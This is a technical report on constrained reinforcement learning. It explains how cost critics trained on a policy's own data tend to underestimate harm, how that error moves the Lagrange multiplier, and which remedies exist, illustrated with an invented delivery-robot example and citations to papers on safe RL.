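# Cost critics trained on the data of the policy they constrain

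## The constrained agent, its cost critic and the loop between them

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the harm it causes, on average, below a fixed limit. The agent may be a robot, a driving program or a language model. It learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward (a number that measures how well the action served the task) and arrives in a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

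At each step the environment, or a person watching, records a second number, the cost, to measure harm. For example, the cost might be 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. Harm often comes several steps after the action that led to it, so many methods also train a cost critic, usually a neural network, to predict how much cost will follow from an action. The critic learns from what the agent does, and the agent changes its behaviour in response to the critic, so a mistake in either one can cause mistakes in the other.

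### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function, a non-negative cost function, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a threshold $d$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward or cost by $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

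Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

The cost limit $d$ applies to the average total cost, so a policy can respect it and still do harm on a particular run. The meaning of that total depends on the cost signal. In the speed-limit tasks of *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), a simulated robot receives a cost of 1 for every step above the permitted speed, and the limit is 5 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted total can only be 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets its limit on that probability.

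Consider an invented delivery robot that chooses between two routes on every trip. The corridor earns a reward of 1 and carries a fall probability of 0.001. The short cut earns 2 and carries a fall probability of 0.05. The owner allows 0.01 falls per trip. Always taking the short cut breaks the limit five times over, while always taking the corridor uses only a tenth of the allowance. If the robot takes the short cut on a fraction $p$ of trips, the limit requires

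$$0.001\,(1-p) + 0.05\,p \le 0.01,$$

which gives $p \le 9/49$, or about 18%. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy takes the short cut on about 18% of trips and earns 1.184 per trip on average.

The robot's best policy involves a random choice. Without a cost limit it would not need one, since some deterministic policy is always optimal. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy need not randomise in more than $K$ states. The robot has one limit and randomises at one fork. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* reaches a similar bound for discounted totals. With a single limit, the robot could also avoid randomising by following a fixed schedule, here taking the short cut on nine of every 49 trips.

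Algorithms rarely solve for such a mixture directly. Most fold the limit into the objective by means of a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a weight on cost against reward:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The formula has hardly changed between *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For a given $\lambda$, the policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The outer minimisation raises $\lambda$ when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below.

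For the robot, the corridor scores $1 - 0.001\lambda$ and the short cut $2 - 0.05\lambda$, leaving out the term $\lambda d$, which is the same for both. The two scores are equal at $\lambda = 1/0.049$, about 20.4. Below that value the robot should always take the short cut, and above it always the corridor. At that value every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the objective does not single out 18%. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) makes the general point that fixing the multiplier $\lambda$, even at its optimal value, does not turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one. The algorithm therefore has to keep updating both the policy and $\lambda$. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* changes the policy quickly and $\lambda$ slowly, so that the policy has roughly adapted to one value of $\lambda$ before moving on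 to the next.

The multiplier of 20.4 is also the reward gained per additional permitted fall, so relaxing the limit from 0.01 to 0.02 falls per trip would add about 0.204 to the average reward. The multiplier stays finite because the robot has a policy that keeps it strictly below the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) assumes that such a policy exists and uses a lemma from earlier work to bound the optimal multiplier. The bound is the reward that the strictly safe policy gives up, divided by its margin below the limit. A robot that always keeps to the corridor gives up 0.184 and has a margin of 0.009, so the bound is also 20.4.

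### What the cost critic predicts and how it learns

All this arithmetic takes the fall probabilities as given. A robot that has to learn them needs an estimate, and the cost critic supplies it. The quantity it approximates is

$$Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t c_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Bigr],$$

the expected total cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. When the cost is a single failure, the literature often uses the name safety critic, and the output is a (usually discounted) probability of failure.

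The superscript $\pi$ matters because an action's cost-to-come depends on the policy followed afterwards. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) notes that if the training data include the random behaviour from the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe, because reckless actions follow it in the data. A critic can therefore be accurate for the policy that produced its data but wrong for the policy that now uses it.

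There are two basic ways to fit the critic. The first, Monte Carlo estimation, waits for an episode to end, adds up the discounted costs that followed each state and action, and moves the prediction towards that sum. Its estimates are unbiased, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, because the target is an observed total. They are also noisy, and the noise is severe when harm is rare. If a robot falls on average once in 1,000 trips down the corridor, it has a 37% chance of making 1,000 trips without a fall, and its average recorded cost is then zero.

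The second way uses single steps. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent observes a cost $c$ and a next state $s'$. The learner picks the next action $a'$ as the policy would and moves the prediction $Q_C(s,a)$ towards

$$c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a').$$

The critic bootstraps, meaning that its target contains its own estimate for the next state. Srinivasan and colleagues use the version for a single failure, where the target is 1 if the state is already a failure and $\gamma Q_C(s',a')$ otherwise. They compute the target with a delayed copy of the network so that it does not shift with every update.

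Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from unfinished episodes, and usually from far fewer of them, but an error in one state's estimate spreads to the states before it. Suppose every fall on the short cut happens on a ramp halfway along, and the critic puts the danger at the foot of the ramp at 0.02 when the truth is 0.05. The agent incurs no cost between the entrance and the ramp, so (with $\gamma = 1$) the target for the entrance is also 0.02, and the entrance inherits the error. Trips over the ramp will correct the estimate at its foot, and later updates must then carry the correction back to the entrance. Many algorithms compromise by adding up the observed costs of several steps before they add the critic's estimate.

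### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are experience gathered by the current policy. Off-policy data come from somewhere else, most often from earlier versions of the same policy. The learner stores them in a replay buffer as records of the form (state, action, next state, reward, cost). Replay lets the learner use each record many times. It also reduces the similarity between neighbouring samples, which makes neural networks easier to train.

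The environment alone determines which cost and next state follow from a given state and action, so a step that the robot took a month ago is still valid evidence about that step. Bootstrapping can use this old step and draw $a'$ from the current policy, so that the target refers to present behaviour even where the record does not. The total cost of an old episode cannot be updated in this way, because the old policy chose all of its actions. The old policies also determine the coverage of the data, that is, the range of states and actions on which the critic has evidence, and no treatment of old records changes this.

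Another hazard is the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and an approximate value function, which *Reinforcement Learning* calls the "deadly triad". The standard example has seven states and a reward of zero everywhere, so the correct value of every state is zero, which the approximating function can represent exactly. The parameters still grow without bound when they are trained on data from a different policy. The same update is guaranteed to converge if the data is on-policy and the function is linear.

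On-policy methods discard experience and so have to gather more, which is a safety problem when gathering it involves falls. Off-policy methods need to gather less, but Li and colleagues report that existing safe methods are still predominantly on-policy because off-policy ones tend to underestimate the cumulative cost and then exceed the limit.

### Predicting the signal and replacing it

So far the cost signal has recorded an observable event, such as whether the robot fell. When a language model writes a harmful answer, there is often no such event to record, and people cannot read every answer during training. The usual remedy is to train a harm model and use its output as the cost signal.

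In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on human judgements of harm. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they also ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. From these labels the network learned to give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a cost of zero at every token (a word or piece of a word) except the last, where the cost is the network's score. The researchers update $\lambda$ using a running average of those scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) poses the usual constrained problem, which is to maximise the learned reward, less a penalty for drifting from a reference model, while keeping the expected harm score below a threshold.

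Dai and colleagues call their harm model a cost model, which is easy to confuse with a cost critic, but new samples from the policy can correct only the critic. Suppose the robot's critic predicts a fall probability of 0.001 on the short cut. A hundred trips will produce about five falls, and each is a training example that contradicts the prediction. If a harm model scores a dangerous set of instructions as harmless, however, the recorded cost is low, and a critic trained on that record will correctly predict a low cost. $\lambda$ will not rise in response, and more samples of the same kind will seem to confirm the score. The error can be found only if a person reads and labels the text.

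Dai and colleagues collected new labels in three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers judged responses from the most recent model, and the researchers then retrained the harm model. Liu and colleagues list the lack of ground-truth references and the shift in the distribution of responses among the weaknesses of learned reward and cost models. Their own algorithms replace these models with human evaluators, who assess trajectories at every policy update. This keeps the feedback accurate but takes a lot of the evaluators' time. A single system can contain both a harm model and a second predictor, since the training algorithm still has to estimate how each token changes the harm model's final score.

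### Once round the loop

The policy's steps go into the data used to train the critic, and the critic in turn steers the policy. It can do so in three ways, all of which appear in the algorithm of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

The critic affects the policy most directly through the policy update. Training shifts probability towards actions with a high value of $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$, where $Q_R$ is the corresponding prediction for reward, so actions with a high predicted cost become less frequent. The critic can also act through $\lambda$ when the algorithm adjusts it by comparing the average predicted cost with the limit. Wu and colleagues regard the cost estimate as the link between these two updates, since both use it.

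The third route is to veto actions before the agent executes them. The algorithm samples an action from the policy, executes it if the predicted failure probability is below a threshold, and otherwise samples again. In practice, Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw 100 candidates and take the one with the lowest predicted failure probability, even if none is below the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every rejected action to zero and rescale the rest. Their critic shows the circularity most plainly, because they train it on runs of the policy it constrains, so it has to predict the failures of a policy whose behaviour depends on its predictions.

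The robot starts with $\lambda = 0$ and an untrained critic. The short cut gives twice as much reward as the corridor, so the policy soon takes it on nearly every trip. After 200 trips the data contain about ten falls, and the critic's estimate for the short cut settles near 0.05. $\lambda$ rises, and once it passes 20.4 the policy switches to the corridor. The next 200 trips contain hardly any short cuts and, with a probability of about 82%, no falls. Average cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ decreases, and the policy comes to favor the short cut again. A well-tuned algorithm damps these swings and ends near the mixture that takes the short cut on 18% of trips, where 1,000 trips bring about ten falls, nine of them on the short cut.

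Some of those falls are necessary for learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent that learns purely online, and only from a record of failures, must fail a few times. How much it learns from those failures depends on the critic, and while the robot keeps to the corridor, the critic estimates the cost of the short cut entirely from old trips.

The loop can go wrong in three ways. A policy trained to keep predicted cost low tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Once the policy avoids an action, it generates no new data to correct the critic's prediction for that action, whether the prediction is too high or too low. And as the recent data come to contain mostly safe behaviour, a critic that keeps training on them can lose what it learned from earlier failures.

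## Why minimising an estimated cost makes the estimate too low

Cost estimates can be correct on average and still be too low for the action that the agent picks. Suppose the delivery robot can climb either the left or the right side of the ramp on the short cut, and the true probability of a fall is 0.05 on each side. The critic's estimate for each side is either 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, with equal probability and independently of the other. If the robot picks the side with the lower estimate, that estimate is 0.04 in three cases out of four and 0.06 in the fourth, an average of 0.045. The robot still falls on 5% of these trips.

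### The minimum of noisy estimates

Let $q_i$ be the true expected cost of action $i$ and $q_i + \epsilon_i$ the critic's estimate, where each error $\epsilon_i$ has mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_i (q_i + \epsilon_i)\bigr] \le \min_i q_i .$$

The minimum estimate never exceeds the estimate for any particular action, so its average cannot exceed that action's true cost. This holds even for the action with the lowest true cost.

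Thrun and Schwartz (1993) described the same effect for reward in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest estimate among the next actions. Taking a maximum favours overestimates just as taking a minimum favours underestimates, so their results apply to cost with the sign reversed. For $n$ equally good actions with independent errors uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, they calculated an average bias of $\varepsilon\,(n-1)/(n+1)$, multiplied by the discount factor. Before discounting, the bias is about $0.33\,\varepsilon$ for two actions and $0.82\,\varepsilon$ for ten.

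Suppose $n$ actions have the same true cost, and the errors in their estimated costs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected minimum estimate is then $\sigma m_n$ below the true cost, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal variables. This gap is about $0.56\sigma$ with two actions and $1.54\sigma$ with ten.

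The bias is largest when all actions have the same true cost. If one action's cost is so far below the rest that the error ranges do not overlap, the minimum always falls on that action and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and a small one in games with few good moves. By this standard, a cost critic is prone to the bias when harm is rare, because most actions in most states lead to the same small expected cost and only the errors determine which one looks safest.

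The lowest cost estimate can be too low even when the errors are neither random nor independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if $n$ actions have equal value and their errors sum to zero with a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(n-1)}$. For costs, the lowest estimate must be too low by at least the same amount, which for ten actions is a third of the root-mean-square error. They also fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free values at a few states. The maximum over ten actions was still too high almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but was less accurate between them, so using a larger network does not necessarily prevent the error.

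### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

A cost critic that bootstraps puts the low estimate for the next state into its target for the present one. Suppose the target contains an explicit minimum, every state offers $n$ equally costly actions, and the estimates carry fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ at every backup (every step at which one state's estimate enters another's target). If the average bias is $b$, the next target has a bias of $\gamma(b - \sigma m_n)$. The bias stops changing when

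$$b = \gamma\,(b - \sigma m_n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = -\frac{\gamma\,\sigma\, m_n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and two actions, $b$ is about $-5.6$, a hundred times the bias of a single backup. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on 2.5% of its steps, or 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, has a discounted total cost of about 2.5. The noise is only 4% of that total, yet the estimate would settle near $-3.1$, which is impossible for a cost that is never negative.

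The bias in real critics should be much smaller than this figure. A network's errors persist from one update to the next, and each update averages over many samples, so the noise is not fresh at every backup. In most states, the actions do not all have the same true cost. The chain of backups also stops when the episode ends, and ten backups before the end, the same formula gives a bias of $-0.53$. Many critics also cannot output a value below zero. Mixing observed costs into the target weakens the effect further, as Thrun and Schwartz noted for observed rewards, because an observed cost contains no estimate to minimise.

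The accumulation can still be large in practice. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal with a reward of 1. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. With their best approximator, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) gives a more general account that does not depend on taking a minimum. Each update leaves a small residual error, so the critic estimates the expected total of future rewards minus the discounted sum of future residuals. Residuals that cancel have little effect on the estimate, but taking a minimum gives them all the same sign, so they accumulate.

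### A policy that also pursues reward

A Lagrangian policy trades cost against reward by preferring actions with a high value of $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$. It can therefore choose an action because the cost critic underestimates its cost or because the reward critic overestimates its reward. The cited papers apply the argument about pure minimisation to the Lagrangian case without distinguishing the two cases. The derivation that follows is original to this report.

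Take $n$ actions with equal true reward and equal true cost. The reward estimates have independent normal errors $\epsilon_r$ with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and the cost estimates have independent normal errors $\epsilon_c$ with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The policy picks the action with the largest score error

$$u = \epsilon_r - \lambda \epsilon_c, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(u) = \sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_c^2 .$$

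The winning score error has an expected value of $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_c^2}$. For normal variables, the expected cost error given the score error is $-\lambda\sigma_c^2\,u/(\sigma_r^2+\lambda^2\sigma_c^2)$. Substituting the first result into the second gives the expected error in the cost of the chosen action:

$$\text{bias} = -\,\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_c^2\, m_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_c^2}} .$$

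At $\lambda = 0$ the bias is zero, because the policy ignores cost and its choice is independent of the cost errors. As $\lambda$ increases, the bias grows in magnitude and approaches its full value of $-\sigma_c m_n$. If reward and cost estimates are equally noisy, the bias in standard deviations is as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
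| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −1.09 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −1.38 |
| 10 | −0.56 | −1.53 |
| Cost alone | −0.56 | −1.54 |

The bias depends on how $\lambda\sigma_c$ compares with $\sigma_r$, so the units of reward and cost matter. If the reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the cost errors one of 0.01, then at the robot's multiplier of 20.4 the cost errors affect the score about twice as much as the reward errors. Choosing between two equal sides of the ramp then produces 90% of the full bias, and the critic's estimate for the chosen side averages about 0.045 instead of 0.05. If a critic used these choices in its targets under the conditions of the bootstrapping example, with $\lambda = 1$ and reward noise also 0.1, the limiting bias would be about $-3.9$ instead of $-5.6$.

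The result depends on two of the assumptions. If the actions differ in true reward by much more than the noise, reward decides the choice and the cost bias shrinks. If the reward and cost errors are correlated, the bias can change sign. For example, critics that overestimate how fast an action will make the robot go may overestimate both its reward and its cost. With a correlation of $\rho > 0$ between the errors, the estimated cost of the chosen action is too high on average when $\lambda$ is below $\rho\sigma_r/\sigma_c$ and too low when $\lambda$ is above it. The formula therefore predicts a clear underestimate when $\lambda$ is large, but gives no firm prediction when $\lambda$ is small.

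### Why methods without an explicit minimum are affected

Some safety critics take an explicit minimum. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) trains its critic on the current cost plus the discounted minimum of the critic's estimates over all next actions. Even without noise, this target would be too low for the current policy, because it is the cost of always taking the safest action next. At the fork between the corridor and the short cut, the minimum is 0.001, whereas the robot's best policy has an expected cost of 0.01.

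Most Lagrangian methods instead compute the target from the next action the policy would take, and on-policy methods fit their critics to data the current policy has just collected. If the policy is fixed and the estimation errors are unrelated to its choices, these targets have no minimisation bias. It is therefore puzzling that on-policy methods underestimate cost at all.

The estimate becomes too low because the policy changes in response to it, as a small example shows. Suppose every action near the current one has the same true cost, but the critic's estimate has a slope $g$ whose sign is random and whose mean is zero. The policy takes a step of $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This changes the estimated cost by $-\eta g^2$, whichever sign $g$ has, while the true cost stays the same. The average bias after one step is therefore $-\eta\operatorname{Var}(g)$, even though the algorithm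 never explicitly takes a minimum. If the policy instead follows reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the errors in the estimated reward and cost slopes are independent, the bias becomes $-\eta\lambda\operatorname{Var}(g)$, which is zero at $\lambda=0$.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a more general version for reward as part of the case for their algorithm, TD3. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, turn it round for cost. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a small step that lowers the estimated cost, and $\pi$ the policy after a step from the same starting point that lowers the true cost. With $\hat Q_C$ and $Q_C$ averaged over states,

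$$\hat Q_C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat Q_C(\pi) \;\le\; Q_C(\pi) \;\le\; Q_C(\hat\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ moved in the direction that reduces the estimate fastest, and the last because $\pi$ moved in the direction that reduces the true cost fastest. The middle one is an assumption that the estimate is not too high at $\pi$, the policy a perfect critic would have produced. Together, the three inequalities show that the critic underestimates the cost of the policy the agent actually adopts, or at best gets it right.

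Gao and colleagues justify the middle inequality by the unavoidable noise in function approximation, but noise with mean zero does not bias the estimate in either direction. It makes the assumption reasonable only for a critic that is right on average. If the critic's estimate starts out too high, the policy step lowers it, but it may still exceed the true cost.

The argument also concerns a policy that is reducing cost alone, which Gao and colleagues have in mind for periods when the constraint is violated. For a Lagrangian policy, the same inequalities show only that the critics overestimate the combined score $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$, not how much of the error is in the cost. In the normal model above, the cost's share of the error is $\lambda^2\sigma_c^2/(\sigma_r^2+\lambda^2\sigma_c^2)$, so with equally noisy estimates it is half at $\lambda=1$ and about 1% at $\lambda=0.1$.

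A single small step produces a small bias, but Fujimoto and colleagues warn that it can grow over many updates. If the critic rates a bad action too favourably, the policy takes that action more often, and the critic's next targets then include the same estimate. On-policy methods partly limit this growth by collecting new data after each update. The remaining bias should depend on how far the policy moves before the critic adjusts.

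### Remedies designed for reward

The best-known remedy for overestimated reward is to train two sets of estimates, pick the best action with one and take its value from the other, as van Hasselt does in *Double Q-learning*. An error that makes an action look best in the first set is then not systematically repeated in the second. The double estimator sometimes underestimates the true maximum, so with cost it would occasionally overestimate the true minimum, which is the safer error.

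The two estimators are rarely fully separate. Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version for deep networks, uses a delayed copy of the same network as the second estimator. On six Atari games, its value estimates were much closer to the rewards the agents obtained than the standard algorithm's were. The standard algorithm's scores dropped when its overestimation began. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the correction did little in actor-critic methods, where a separate network represents the policy, because the policy changes so slowly that the value network and its delayed copy stay almost identical. Two separately trained critics did better but did not remove the bias, because they share a replay buffer and use each other's estimates as targets.

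TD3 therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that this may underestimate reward, because the policy avoids undervalued actions and so the error does not spread as an overestimate would. For cost, underestimates are the errors that spread, because the policy avoids actions whose cost is overestimated and favours those whose cost is underestimated.

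For costs, the equivalent of TD3's rule is to take the higher estimate, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so with two critics drawn from a set of four. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) instead uses the lower of its two safety critics' estimates in their training target, to prevent overestimation. If the two estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, this lowers the target by $0.56\sigma$ on average, even when the agent has only one available action.

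More often the cost critic gets no correction. SAC-Lagrangian, a common baseline, adds a cost critic and a multiplier to the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes it as using the lower estimate from two reward critics but having only one cost critic. It therefore guards against overestimating reward but not against underestimating cost.

### What the measurements show

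To measure the bias, researchers freeze the policy during training, run it for many episodes, average the discounted costs and compare the result with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lagrangian on two example tasks, with 100 test episodes for each comparison. They plotted the difference over training and described the underestimation as severe. The policies also satisfied the constraint poorly. When Wu and colleagues replaced the single estimate with a deliberately high one from several critics, the estimate became too high instead of too low.

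Gao and colleagues made the comparison for two algorithms that are usually on-policy, using 1,000 episodes for each true value. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) keeps each new policy close to the old one and handles the limit directly, without carrying a multiplier from one update to the next. PID-Lagrangian adjusts $\lambda$ with a controller that responds to the size, accumulation and rate of change of the violation. The simulated robots had to reach a goal or circle a point without entering forbidden areas, or run below a speed limit. Gao and colleagues report that both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost across environments during training. Like Wu and colleagues, they show the size of the underestimates as curves. The bias approached zero with a method that adds cost near stored unsafe states.

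The two studies are good evidence that underestimation is not limited to replayed data. They are weaker evidence about its cause. Both attribute it to minimisation, but their comparisons show only that the estimates were too low, and several other mechanisms would also make them too low.

The critic's average can be fairly compared with measured costs only if both refer to the same states. For this reason, Fujimoto and colleagues, who found clear overestimates of reward on two simulated walking tasks, started their 1,000 test episodes from states in the replay buffer. Liu, Zhang and Cong subtract the measured cost of recent episodes from the critic's average over replayed states and use the difference to correct the critic. They caution that the two averages involve different states and different remaining horizons, so the difference is not an unbiased estimate of the critic's error. For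 example, a perfect critic would appear to overestimate cost if the buffer held many states from an earlier, more dangerous policy.

### Other causes, and results with the opposite sign

Missing data can cause the same underestimation even when no minimum is taken. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with one step and two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The learned model predicts the rewards exactly, but its data contain no instance of the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. It underestimates the unsafe action's cost by 1 whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the policy chooses that action for its reward.

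When harm is rare, chance alone often produces a milder underestimate, because a short record, such as the robot's 200 trips down the corridor, usually contains no falls. The average of the recorded costs is therefore probably too low in any one training run, but it is unbiased over many repetitions because the few records that contain a fall give values that are far too high.

Li and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, blaming the sparsity of the cost signal. They measured the cost bias on five navigation tasks with scattered hazards, using a cost limit of 10 and ten random seeds. The critics underestimated cost early in training, when the policies also broke the limit. Li and colleagues consider this underestimation, rather than the exploration method, the main bottleneck in such tasks. The timing fits their account at least as well as the minimisation account, which predicts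 little bias while $\lambda$ is still small. Wu and colleagues found that their deliberately raised cost estimate was too high at first for a hopping robot, but not on a navigation task with sparse costs.

Li and colleagues no longer found a general underestimate later in training. The bias of their own method, which pools the predictions of several critics, converged to zero on all five tasks, while the other off-policy methods were either too conservative or unstable. This is consistent with the earlier measurements, since all of these methods raise the cost estimate on purpose or train the policy on the upper tail of the predicted costs. The sign of the final error therefore depends on the correction as well as on the bias from minimisation.

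There is also indirect evidence that plain SAC-Lagrangian does not always have a large, lasting bias. Liu, Zhang and Cong trained it on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average test cost was between 0.5 and 27.1 on seven tasks and 195.3 on the eighth. In their formulas, $\lambda$ depends on the critic alone. If the software followed them, a severe underestimate at the end of training should have left the cost far above the limit on more of the tasks. This inference fails if the software adjusted $\lambda$ using the costs of whole episodes, as many implementations do.

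Once the policy responds to the cost critic, it minimises the predicted cost, and a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero adds to the resulting underestimation. *Safety Modulation* (2025) uses such a penalty to keep the critic from overestimating future risk. The rationale is that the agent maximises reward, whereas cost is passive feedback from the environment. This is a fair description only of a policy with $\lambda=0$, which does not respond to the critic.

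Overestimates can still occur. If a critic's output cannot be negative, any error on a perfectly safe action must be an overestimate. If a critic lags behind an improving policy, its estimates still reflect the earlier policy's more frequent falls. In both cases the estimate may already be too high at the comparison policy, and the argument from TD3 no longer applies. If the policy is becoming more dangerous, the lag makes the estimate too low instead.

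*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) suggests that several causes can act together. Its safety critic was so biased that the agent could not learn safe policies, and the techniques of Fujimoto and colleagues did not correct the bias. The paper attributes it to off-policy data, one-step targets and camera images that show only part of the state.

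An experiment could separate the effect of minimisation from that of missing data by training policies at several fixed values of $\lambda$, each with a new critic fitted to the same records. If the reward and cost errors are not strongly correlated, minimisation bias should be close to zero at $\lambda=0$ and grow as $\lambda$ increases. If the records lack an event that an action can cause, the resulting underestimate would already be present at $\lambda=0$ wherever the policy takes that action.

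## How a wrong cost estimate moves the Lagrange multiplier

An algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier in a few steps. It runs the policy, obtains a figure $\hat J_C$ for the policy's average total cost, and subtracts the cost limit. It then multiplies the difference by a learning rate $\eta$ and adds the result to $\lambda$, setting $\lambda$ to zero if it would otherwise be negative:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\bigr\}.$$

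The next policy update uses the new $\lambda$. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also divides the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise make the steps too large.

With $\eta = 100$, $\lambda$ rises faster than it falls as the delivery robot switches between its two routes. On the short cut, cost is 0.04 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 4 per update and, starting from zero, passes 20.4 at the sixth update. In the corridor, cost is only 0.009 below the limit, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.9 per update. Because cost cannot be negative, an update can lower $\lambda$ by at most $\eta d$, but a bad batch can raise it by much more. The rises and falls cancel over a full cycle, so the robot spends 9/49 of the updates on the short cut, and the cost averaged over the two policies equals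 the limit even though the short-cut policy breaks it.

The multiplier's learning rate is hard to choose. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to an open-source library of safe-learning algorithms, warns that a large learning rate or initial $\lambda$ may lead to low reward, while small values may lead to constraint violations.

### Why cost errors matter more than reward errors

Wu and colleagues point out that a reward estimate can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A cost estimate is different because the algorithm compares it with an absolute limit $d$. Near the limit, a small error can reverse the sign of $\hat J_C - d$ and so move $\lambda$ in the wrong direction.

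Suppose the robot's reward critic estimates the value of the short cut at 1.5 instead of 2. The two routes then score the same at $\lambda = 0.5/0.049$, about 10.2, instead of 20.4. The multiplier settles there, and the robot still takes the short cut on 18% of trips. An error like this would change the robot's behaviour only if the critic estimated a lower value for the short cut than for the corridor.

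Suppose the reward critic is right and the cost critic's estimates for both routes are too high by 0.01. The estimated difference in cost between the routes is correct, so the policy makes the right choice at any given $\lambda$. But the estimated cost of the corridor is 0.011, which is above the limit. If $\lambda$ is updated using the estimate, it rises indefinitely and the robot never takes the short cut.

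When the robot has several choices to make, ranking them correctly is not quite enough, because the size of each reward difference also affects where the robot uses up its allowance of falls. A wrong reward estimate can lead the robot to waste the allowance on a poor short cut, but it does not increase the allowance as long as the figure used to update $\lambda$ is accurate.

### Estimated cost and measured cost

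An estimate-driven design computes $\hat J_C$ by averaging the critic's predictions over a sample of states and actions, while a measurement-driven design adds up the costs recorded in completed episodes. Many papers write the update with $J_C(\pi)$ in either case, so readers cannot tell from the formula alone which design a paper uses.

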